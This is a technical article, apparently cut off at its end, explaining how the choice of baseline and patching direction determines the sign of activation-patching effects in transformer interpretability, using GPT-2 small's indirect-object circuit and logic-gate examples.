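# How the choice of baseline sets the sign of activation-patching effects

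## What activation patching measures

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a particular output. A researcher runs the network, replaces part of its internal state with a value from elsewhere, lets the computation finish and measures how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

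Researchers mostly use patching on language models, to find the parts that produce a correct answer. Sometimes overwriting a part makes the correct answer stronger. This can mean that the part was holding the answer back, and researchers have described such parts as negative or suppressive. But the effect also depends on what the researcher put in the part's place, among other choices, so the part may not have been holding the answer back.

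### A language model as a running sum

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The models in question here are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer in turn computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth it is just the original encoding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. No layer erases anything from it, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. At the end of the computation:

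final vector = encoding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all feed-forward layers

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, and the weights sum to one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head takes a weighted average of information from these tokens, transforms it and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, which is why researchers can study them one at a time.

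A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons. A *component* is any part whose output a researcher can replace, such as a head, a feed-forward layer or one neuron. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model often used for this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and its vectors are 768 numbers long.

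To predict the next token, the model rescales the final vector at the last position and takes its dot product with one output direction for each token in the vocabulary, giving raw scores called *logits*. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities. These depend only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Patching studies often use the *logit difference* as a score, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. When it equals 2, the correct answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the wrong one.

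Because the final vector is a sum of component outputs, a researcher can also use *direct logit attribution*, which projects one component's output onto the answer's output direction. This needs no second run, but it misses the component's indirect effect through later components. Ordinary patching measures the direct and indirect effects together, since everything after the patch runs again.

### One experiment, from cache to score

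GPT-style models complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which components handle the landmark, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair this prompt with "The Louvre is in", whose answer is "Paris". The first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted prompt.

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save (cache) the output of every component.
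2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in". At the chosen component, say one feed-forward layer, discard the output and write in the saved one from the Louvre run.
3. Let all the later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. Score the result, here by the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and compare it with the score of the untouched Colosseum run.

The researcher then repeats steps 2 to 4 for every component of interest.

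Suppose the untouched Colosseum run scores 4. If patching one component lowers the score to 1, the component's own activation gives a score 3 points higher than the Louvre activation does. If patching another component raises the score to 5, its own activation gives a score 1 point lower than the Louvre activation does. The second component is the kind that people tend to describe with the word "inhibits".

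The choice of prompt pair determines which components the experiment can find. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so a component that represents only the language, or only that a place name should come next, has much the same output in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the components that represent the language, and might miss those that recall the fact.

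The transfer can also go the other way, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines activation patching in this direction, as corrupting the prompt, restoring one clean activation and measuring how much of the original answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction denoising and the reverse noising. Ablation, the older practice of disabling a component, also overwrites an activation, but the new value need not come from a matched prompt.

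| Method | Source of the activation | Run that receives it | How to compute the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Run on the corrupted prompt | Clean run | Clean score minus patched score |
| Denoising | Run on the clean prompt | Corrupted run | Patched score minus corrupted score |
| Zero ablation | No run; every number is zero | Clean run | Clean score minus patched score |
| Mean ablation | Average over a set of inputs | Clean run | Clean score minus patched score |
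| Resample ablation | Run on another input | Clean run | Clean score minus patched score |

Noising is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen input, and some researchers use the two names interchangeably. Nothing in training makes zero a neutral output for a component, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which relies on zero ablation, includes a second round of experiments with mean ablation. Mean ablation is also ambiguous, because it removes only what varies across the averaged inputs and keeps whatever they share.

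### The sign convention

Published papers differ in the order of subtraction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines the effect as the score of the untouched run minus the score of the patched run. Zhang and Nanda subtract in the opposite order. Each order suits a different direction of patching. The survey's formula, applied unchanged to denoising, would give a negative number for a component that restores the right answer.

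Fixing the order by activation, and not by which run the researcher patched, avoids the problem. The *effect* of a component is the score with its clean activation minus the score with the replacement value, in the same receiving run. In symbols, let S(a, r) be the score of run r when the component's output is a. With c for the clean activation and b for the replacement value, the effect is

E = S(c, r) − S(b, r).

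In noising, r is the clean run, which already has the clean activation, so S(c, r) is the score of the untouched run and S(b, r) is the patched score. The component that lowered the Colosseum run's score from 4 to 1 when patched has an effect of 4 − 1 = 3, and the one that raised it from 4 to 5 has an effect of 4 − 5 = −1.

In denoising, r is the corrupted run, so the corrupted-prompt activation is already in place and serves as b without being patched in. S(c, r) is the patched score. Suppose the untouched Louvre run scores −4, still measured as "Rome" minus "Paris", and restoring the component's Colosseum activation raises the score to −2.5. The effect is −2.5 − (−4) = 1.5. In both noising and denoising, a positive effect means that the clean activation favours the correct answer more than b does. The two effects can differ in size and even in sign, because the rest of the network is in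 a different state in each run.

A component is *supportive* if its effect is positive and *suppressive* if its effect is negative, relative to a stated replacement value, run and score. Zhang and Nanda divide the logit-difference effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so that 1 means full restoration. This division does not change the sign as long as the clean score is higher than the corrupted score.

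### The indirect object task and its heads

Much of the evidence on suppressive components comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that does not repeat. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) tested GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 such prompts, built from 15 templates. The correct name had a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

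"Interpretability in the Wild" searched for the circuit behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, meaning the subset of components that performs the task, and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its main tool was path patching, a narrower form of noising that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. The replacement output came from a prompt of the same form with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated and there was no correct answer.

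The circuit finds the name that occurs twice, keeps attention away from it, and copies the remaining name. Five of the seven classes matter most for the sign of patching effects. A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name repeats |
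| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S is the subject, "John") |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone, then take over much of their role |

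The other two classes, induction heads and previous-token heads, form a second route for detecting the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had overlooked any name movers. When they knocked out all three known name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Researchers now call this partial recovery *self-repair*, in which later components change their output after an ablation and make up some of the loss. Four of the backup heads resemble the ordinary name movers, while one of the others, 9.7, attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

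Wang and colleagues report the raw change after a patch, so the name movers appear in their results as drops in the logit difference and the two negative name movers as large increases. The convention above reverses those signs. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) already subtracts the ablated value from the clean one, and reports a combined effect for the two negative name movers of −2.27 under mean ablation and −2.34 under zero ablation. Ablating them therefore increases GPT-2 small's logit difference in favour of the correct name by more than two logits.

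Nobody knows for certain why a trained model would contain such heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads hedge the prediction and so limit the loss when the model is wrong. The circuit remains a standard test case, and *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses the published head numbers as the starting pool for a new search on GPT-2 small.

### A property of the head, or of a comparison

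"Head 10.7 inhibits the answer" describes a difference between two states of GPT-2 small, rather than a fact about the head alone. Wang and colleagues compared the model when the head's own output reached the logits with the model when the logits received the head's output from a prompt about three unrelated people. When they repeated the measurement after knocking out the name movers, the effect of 10.7 was positive, even though the head's weights had not changed.

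The names of the heads can also mislead readers about the sign of their effects. The S-inhibition heads inhibit the name movers' attention to "John", but patching their signal to the name movers lowers the logit difference, so they are supportive by the definition above.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that affect the outcome of a comparison but that papers often leave unstated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the choice of replacement value concrete.

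For a matched pair of true and false statements, every possible replacement value for a component can be placed on a single line. The component's clean activation is at +1, its activation on the opposite statement is at −1, and the midpoint between them is at 0. Swapping in the activation from the opposite statement therefore always gives −1, while the positions of zero ablation and mean ablation depend on the data and vary from prompt to prompt. Two researchers who both report "removing" the same component may have compared its clean activation with quite different alternatives, and that difference alone can change the sign of the effect.

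## How the replacement value sets the sign

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so every ablation has to replace that output with something. When the score is a logit difference and only the component's direct contribution to it matters, a few lines of algebra show how the effect's sign depends on the replacement value.

### The linear case

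Let a be the vector that a component adds to the residual stream at the last position, and let b be its replacement. Let u be the output direction of the correct answer minus the output direction of the wrong one. The logit difference is the dot product of u with the final vector. The final vector is a sum, so the component's share of the score is u·a, and everything else in the model contributes some other amount k:

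S(a) = u·a + k

S(b) = u·b + k

E = S(a) − S(b) = u·(a − b)

k cancels, so the effect doesn't depend on how strongly the rest of the model favoured the answer. A head that "writes −2" has u·a = −2, so its output lowers the logit difference by 2.

The formula treats the rescaling that the model applies to the final vector as fixed, although a patch can change it slightly. It also leaves out any change the patch causes in the outputs of later components. Within those limits, it is a good guide. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the logit difference as a mostly linear function of the residual stream, which is one reason they trust it over other scores. If a component always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1, it raises the logit difference by 1 whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability.

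For zero ablation b = 0, and the effect is u·a, which is the same number that direct logit attribution gives. For mean ablation b = μ, the component's average output over a set of inputs, and the effect is u·(a − μ). So

zero-ablation effect − mean-ablation effect = u·μ.

The term u·μ is the component's average contribution to this answer. Zero ablation and mean ablation give effects of opposite sign exactly when u·a lies between zero and u·μ.

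If u·a = −1 and u·μ = −3, the component lowers the logit difference by 1 on this prompt, while its average output would lower it by 3. Replacing the component's output with zero raises the logit difference by 1, so the component is suppressive, with an effect of −1. Replacing it with the average lowers the logit difference by 2, so the component is supportive, with an effect of −1 − (−3) = 2. Both measurements are correct, because the component pushes against the answer on this prompt but does so less than usual.

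With u·μ still at −3, other outputs give these results:

| Component writes (u·a) | Effect against zero | Effect against the mean |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 (suppressive) | −1 (suppressive) |
| −1 | −1 (suppressive) | +2 (supportive) |
| +1 | +1 (supportive) | +4 (supportive) |

If the mean is positive, the signs are reversed, so a component that writes +1 and averages +3 is supportive relative to zero and suppressive relative to the mean. The further u·μ is from zero, the wider the range of written values for which the two methods give opposite signs.

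In the extreme case, a component has the same output on every input. Then a = μ, so the mean-ablation effect is zero and the zero-ablation effect is u·μ. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites Neel Nanda's warning that if a head always adds 100 to the residual stream, zeroing it could badly damage the model even though the head's output doesn't depend on the input. The paper therefore used mean ablation on the first layer of its small model, and the model's mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

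### Fixed answers and changing answers

The size of u·μ depends a good deal on the task. Suppose a model labels statements as true or false, and one head writes +4 on true statements and +2 on false ones, measured as "True" minus "False". The head writes a constant 3 points towards "True", plus 1 point towards the correct label. On a false statement the correct label is "False", so the head's +2 becomes −2 when measured as the correct label minus the incorrect one.

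| Statement | Head writes for the correct answer | Mean writes for the correct answer | Effect against zero | Effect against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +4 | +3 | +4 | +1 |
| False | −2 | −3 | −2 | +1 |

The mean in this table is over equal numbers of true and false statements. Zero ablation makes the head look suppressive on false statements, while mean ablation makes it look supportive on both kinds. If a researcher tests equal numbers of each and reports only the average effect, both methods give +1. The head's lean towards "True" helps on true statements and hurts equally on false ones, so it cancels in the average. In the linear case, any constant replacement would give the same average. The two methods give different results only when the researcher splits the results by answer or tests on an unbalanced set.

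The effect of mean ablation also depends on the mix of inputs in the mean. If 90% of them are true statements, the mean rises from +3 to +3.8, and the head's effect becomes 0.2 on true statements and 1.8 on false ones. If all of them are true, the effect on a true statement is zero. Ahmad and colleagues derive the same dependence for the components they studied in True/False tasks. They add that zero is a neutral replacement for a matched pair of statements only if the midpoint between the component's two activations is zero, and that this is rare for units specialised in the task.

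On a task with fixed answers, a head that favoured "A" on every prompt would look supportive whenever A was right. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, used prompts with four pairs of small numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule (such as A when the two numbers add up to more than 7), followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang computes u·a for each head and subtracts its average after shuffling the labels of the four examples. This leaves the part of the head's contribution that depends on which label goes with which example. The reference is the head's average output on prompts whose labels carry no usable rule, rather than zero or an ordinary dataset mean. The shortlist also includes heads with a large u·a before the subtraction, so a head can qualify by either reference.

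In the indirect object task, the answers change from prompt to prompt, and so does u. Suppose each of 100 names is the correct answer equally often, and a head always lowers the correct name's logit by 2. If the names' output directions don't overlap, the head's average output lowers every name's logit by 2/100, or 0.02. This lowers the correct and wrong names' logits equally, so u·μ is zero and zero ablation agrees with mean ablation.

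Real name directions overlap, and a dataset may use some names more than others, so the mean can still be biased toward one name over another, though probably only slightly. Erramilli measured the combined effect of the two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small against zero and against the mean, and the results differ by only 0.07, about what one would expect from this argument.

### Averages and single draws

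Resample ablation replaces a with the component's output on another input, the donor. With donor outputs b₁ to bₙ, each patch has the effect u·(a − bⱼ), and the average over donors is

(1/n) Σ u·(a − bⱼ) = u·(a − b̄),

where b̄ is the average donor output. If the donors are the same inputs that define μ, then b̄ = μ and the average resample effect equals the mean-ablation effect exactly.

With a single draw, the sign of the effect can still depend on the donor. The component from the earlier example, which writes −1 and has a mean of −3, might write −6 on half of the donors and 0 on the other half. Patching from the first half gives an effect of +5, and patching from the second half gives −1. The average is still +2, but half of all single draws make the component look suppressive. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a balanced pool of true and false statements behaves this way, because a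 donor of the same class changes almost nothing while a donor of the opposite class completely reverses the component's signal. The donors here have a standard deviation of 3, so averaging over 100 independent draws reduces the standard error to 0.3, but the average also hides the sign's dependence on the donor.

Mean ablation and resample ablation no longer give equal effects once the score is nonlinear. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many activations. The two effects can then differ in sign. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the rest of the model is neutral between them. A head writes +1 on the clean prompt, which gives the correct answer a probability of 73.1%. It writes +6 on half of the donors and −2 on the other half, so its mean is +2.

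| Score | Effect under mean ablation | Average effect under resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1 | −1 |
| Probability of the correct answer | −15.0 percentage points | +17.3 percentage points |

Replacing the head's activation with the mean raises the probability to 88.1%, so the head is suppressive by this baseline. Replacing it with each donor's activation in turn gives 99.8% and 11.9%, which average to 55.8%, so by this baseline the head is supportive. The probability can't go much above 99%, so the high donors raise it only a little, while the low donors lower it a lot.

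Nonlinear steps inside the network can have the same consequence even when the score is a logit difference. An average of activations may be a vector that the component never produces, and later components may respond to it differently than to any of the originals. *The Hydra Effect* therefore considers resampling probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is an activation that occurs naturally. In favour of the mean, Li and Janson (2024) show in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that if the rest of the computation is linear, the mean is the constant that changes the model's output least in expected squared distance. For nonlinear networks, they use optimisation to search for the least damaging constant.

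### One head against four references

Suppose that a head in the indirect object task lowers the logit of the correct name by 2 whenever it runs. On "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it takes 2 from "Mary" and so writes −2 on the score "Mary" minus "John". The effect of this one output depends on the reference:

| Replacement | What the head writes there, on "Mary" minus "John" | Effect |
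|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| Prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol | 0 | −2 |
| Same prompt, but Mary gives the drink | +2 | −4 |
| John and Mary at the park, where John hands over a book | −2 | 0 |

On the prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol, the head may change the logits of those names but not those of "Mary" and "John", so patching in its output gives the same result as zero ablation. This is close to the comparison that *Interpretability in the Wild* used to find the negative name movers. On the prompt where Mary gives the drink, the correct answer is "John", and the head lowers that logit by 2. Because the score is still "Mary" minus "John", the head's output counts as +2. The patch therefore replaces −2 with +2, and the effect is twice as large as under zero ablation. In the park prompt, the names have the same roles as in the original, so the patch replaces the output with an identical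 one and the effect is zero.

The head follows the same rule in all four rows, yet a researcher could report that it suppresses the answer strongly, moderately or not at all. The effect could also be positive. If the head wrote −2.5 on the park prompt, perhaps because it attended a little more to "Mary", the effect would be −2 − (−2.5) = +0.5. The head would then count as supporting the answer, even though all it does is push down correct names, because it pushes down harder on the park prompt.

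### Removal or counterfactual

The choice of reference reflects a disagreement about what patching is for. One view is that it should measure a component's total contribution to the answer by removing the component. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this kind of ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer a brain region's function from the problems that follow damage to it. The other view is that patching should change one fact in the input and measure how much the component's response to that fact contributes to the answer.

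Both views can appeal to the same theory of causation, so it can't be used to choose between them. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces patching to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event depends on a cause if the event would not have occurred without it. For a head in a transformer, "without it" is ambiguous, because the head always outputs some vector. Mueller's example swaps "The manager" for "The managers", which changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". But he also counts zero and mean ablation as counterfactual interventions, since they give the component a value that it would not naturally take on that input.

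Matched prompts that differ in one fact, such as the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, are useful because they isolate a component's response to the landmark. Whatever the component contributes because the text is English cancels in a − b. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a similar reason for using mean and resample ablation, which leave generic grammar processing in place and isolate the task. A zero replacement removes the component's generic contribution along with its task-specific one, so the sign of the effect may come from something that has little to do with the behaviour under study.

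A more basic objection to zero is that it has no special meaning in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda state this in a sentence, and a version of it can be proved. In GPT-2, every head adds a learned constant to the information it averages. The attention weights sum to one, so the head's output contains exactly one copy of this constant, whatever the text. The attention layer adds another learned constant after summing its heads. If the weights are edited so that the head's output gains a fixed vector v and the layer's constant loses v, the two changes cancel, and the edited model gives the same output as the original for every input.

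But the head's u·a has changed by u·v. In the earlier case, where u·a was −1 and u·μ was −3, suppose we choose v so that u·v = 3. Now u·a is +2 and u·μ is 0. The head's effect against zero has gone from −1 to +2, while its effect against the mean is still +2. A swap from another prompt would also give the same result before and after the edit. So the sign under zero ablation can depend on how training happened to divide a constant between two sets of weights, even though this division doesn't affect what the model does.

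Zero may also be far from any value that later components normally receive. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that such a value can itself send them a strong, idiosyncratic signal. If the aim is to withhold information, the mean is arguably better because it is the best general guess at an unseen value.

Zero ablation suits questions about complete removal. An engineer who prunes a head from a model deletes its constant along with everything else, and zero ablation shows exactly what happens then. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that an equivalent model with different constants exists. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* similarly tests whether a task fails without a certain set of components. Since deleting any large set will do some harm, it compares the resulting loss with the loss from deleting a random set of the same size and composition.

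Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, likewise zeroed attention heads that appeared in the circuits of models trained for reasoning but not in those of their base models, to test whether the new abilities depended on them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. In one with 7 billion, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. That rise is only four more problems out of thirty, so it may be partly noise. If the gain is real, the larger model did better on that test without those heads, which is useful to know even if it is unclear whether the harm came from their constant output or from their response to the problems.

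Some units do have a natural zero. Mueller accepts zero ablation for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent an activation using a few features from a large dictionary. Nearly all the features are zero on any given input, so zero means that the feature is absent. Something similar may explain an older result in image recognition. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in convolutional networks trained on small photographs, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. Attention heads in language models have no comparable natural zero.

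Counterfactual patching has its own weakness: it inserts false information as well as removing true information. Li and Janson call the first effect spoofing and the second deletion. They imagine a classifier with two inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component. If that component's information is removed, the classifier should be undecided and give each label 50%. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label. Both effects were present in the earlier example where Mary gave the drink. Half of the −4 effect came from removing the original output, and half came from inserting the opposite one. *Beyond Importance* deals directly with the difference between deletion and spoofing.

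*Beyond Importance* (2026) compared how sensitive GPT-2 small's output on factual recall was to swapping a component's content and to deleting it. For the two groups of components the paper examined most closely, swapping had the larger influence, whether deletion meant replacing the content with zero or with the mean.

Li and Janson call an ablation total when the replacement is independent of the input, as it is with zero, the mean or a randomly drawn donor. Replacing the activation with one from a matched counterfactual prompt is only a partial ablation, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original and its activation can still carry information about them. Using the mean removes all the information about the input that the component could pass to later layers, and keeps only the component's constant output. The disagreement is over whether that constant is part of what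 the component does. In the algebra, it contributes the term u·μ, which is the difference between the two effects.

How to test a claim about suppression depends on what the claim is meant to predict. Zero ablation directly tests whether the model would do better without the head. But a constant output, however large, is no evidence that the head lowers the right answer in response to the repeated name. To test that, a researcher has to change which name repeats and see whether the head's output changes with it.

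## Why noising and denoising can disagree about an inhibitor

A researcher who changes which name repeats has two runs, and can copy a head's output from either one into the other. In the linear case, the effect is u·(a − b) in both directions because the rest of the model's contribution cancels. But later components often combine the patched output with other information, and then the same output can help in one run and have no effect, or even do harm, in the other.

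### Four scores

The score Y has two subscripts. The first is the state of the component and the second is the state of the rest of the network, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted.

| | Rest clean | Rest corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | Y₁₁, the untouched clean run | Y₁₀, the denoising patch |
| Component corrupted | Y₀₁, the noising patch | Y₀₀, the untouched corrupted run |

"The rest" means everything the patch can't reach: the prompt, the earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. Later components recompute from the mixture they receive, so their reaction is part of the score. Noising compares the two scores in the left column, and denoising compares the two in the right column:

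noising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁

denoising effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

The difference between the two effects is the *interaction*:

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ − Y₁₀ + Y₀₀.

Suppose one component produced both effects in the Colosseum example, 3 under noising and 1.5 under denoising. The interaction is the difference between them, 1.5. The component's Colosseum activation has twice the effect when the rest of the network has also processed "Colosseum".

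The noising effect is the denoising effect plus the interaction. So the noising and denoising effects have opposite signs exactly when the interaction has the opposite sign to the denoising effect and is larger in magnitude.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show what controls the interaction. Let d be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and e the change in everything that reaches the residual stream around it. Then

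interaction = d · H e,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the score is linear in that region, H is zero and the two directions agree. They also agree if the change of prompt leaves either the component or its surroundings unaltered. A transformer rarely meets the second condition, since the residual stream carries information past every component.

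The formula predicts that noising and denoising will give similar results when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by noising effect and by denoising effect. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the indirect object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it had three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. For a related reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt changes for exploratory work. Such changes raise the sensitivity of denoising, which is typically low, and lower the sensitivity of noising, which is typically high.

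Artificial test cases can hide the disagreement between noising and denoising. Researchers check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, whose correct circuits they know in advance. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. A method that does well on these programs may never have been tested on a case where the two directions disagree.

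### AND, OR and addition

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with logic gates. Two components, A and B, feed a third, whose output is the score. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching A alone gives these scores:

| Gate | Y₁₁ | Y₀₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₀ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
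| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the AND gate, switching A off in the clean run (noising) removes the output, but switching A on in the corrupted run (denoising) has no effect because B is still off. In the OR gate, B keeps the output on when A is switched off in the clean run, but switching A on in the corrupted run is enough to turn the output on. (The word "denoising" appears twice in Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on the OR gate where the logic requires "noising".) Heads that depend on earlier heads behave roughly like AND gates, and backup heads roughly like OR gates.

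Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Neither implies the other, since each input of the AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, and each input of the OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. The tests differ because B stays on during noising and off during denoising.

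"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. When the corrupted prompt is random words, noising identifies the two word encodings, the head, and the neuron, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Patching in its clean activation is enough to restore "Prize", but the clean run needed the earlier parts of the circuit to produce that activation.

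*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The paper calls denoising "the symmetric mode" of noising. The procedures are symmetric because the prompts trade places, but their results may not be symmetric.

An inhibitor's clean activation gives a lower score than its corrupted one, so calling the inhibitor "necessary" or "sufficient" for the right answer would be misleading.

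### A component that blocks the answer

Imagine a component B that is active when a sentence contains "not" and blocks the answer "Rome". Another component, A, is active when the landmark is the Colosseum. The model answers "Rome" if A is active and B is not:

output = A AND NOT B.

The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with A = 1, B = 0 and an output of 1. B is an inhibitor by design, since it can only turn the output off. Patching B with three different corrupted prompts gives:

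| Corrupted prompt | A, B | Y₁₁ | Y₀₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₀ | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is not in | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The Louvre is not in | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The Louvre is in | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is not in", B counts as supportive under both noising and denoising, because B is inactive in the clean run and the answer depends on that inactivity. When the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is not in", only noising B has an effect. Denoising switches B off in the corrupted run, but the output stays at 0 because the prompt doesn't mention the Colosseum. When the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", B has the same value in both runs, so patching it has no effect in either direction.

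None of the six effects is negative. Zero-ablating B in the clean run doesn't reveal the suppression either, because B is already zero there. The suppression appears only in a run where B is active. Zeroing B in the run on "The Colosseum is not in" raises the output from 0 to 1, so B has an effect of −1 when that prompt is the clean one.

Relabelling the prompts causes the same reversal. If a researcher calls "The Colosseum is not in" clean and "The Colosseum is in" corrupted, and still scores "Rome", both directions give −1 instead of +1, although the network is unchanged. The effect compares B's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other, and the labels determine the order of subtraction.

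The middle row is identical to the AND gate's row because the output is A AND B′, where B′ is NOT B and so is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching compares clean with corrupted, not active with inactive, so the scores don't show whether a component must be on or off. To find out, a researcher has to look at the activation itself or remove it on a prompt where it is large.

### When the sign reverses

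In the blocking gate, noising and denoising sometimes disagree about whether B matters, but never about the sign of its effect. The sign can reverse only when a component's influence depends on the direction of some other signal.

Let r be a signal from the rest of the network, equal to +1 when it favours the correct answer and −1 when it favours the wrong one. A switch g turns on a later component that subtracts whatever signal is present:

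Y = −g·r.

On the clean prompt g = 1 and r = +1. On the corrupted prompt g = 0 and r = −1. The four scores are

Y₁₁ = −1, Y₀₁ = 0, Y₁₀ = +1, Y₀₀ = 0.

Noising gives −1 − 0 = −1, so the switch is suppressive, while denoising gives +1 − 0 = +1, so it is supportive. The interaction is −2. The signs differ because the switch causes a signal to be subtracted, which hurts in the clean run, where the signal is correct, and helps in the corrupted run, where it is wrong.

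As it stands, this model does worse on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. Adding the signal itself with a weight of 2 makes it more realistic:

Y = 2r − g·r.

Now the clean run scores +1 and the corrupted run −2, as expected of a model that prefers the right answer on the clean prompt. The noising effect (1 − 2 = −1) and the denoising effect (−1 − (−2) = +1) are the same as before because the added term doesn't depend on g.

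The result depends on which part of the mechanism a researcher patches. The later component writes −g·r, which is −1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching this output instead of the switch changes the clean score from 1 to 2 and the corrupted score from −2 to −3. The effect is −1 in both directions because the patch inserts a fixed number that no longer depends on r, and the final score adds that number. The component therefore looks suppressive in both directions, while the effect of the switch that controls it changes sign.

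### Both directions in GPT-2 small

Sign reversals also occur in a real model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects on the logit difference for every head of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task. Each corrupted prompt had the same template as its clean partner but different names, none of which repeated.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
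|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
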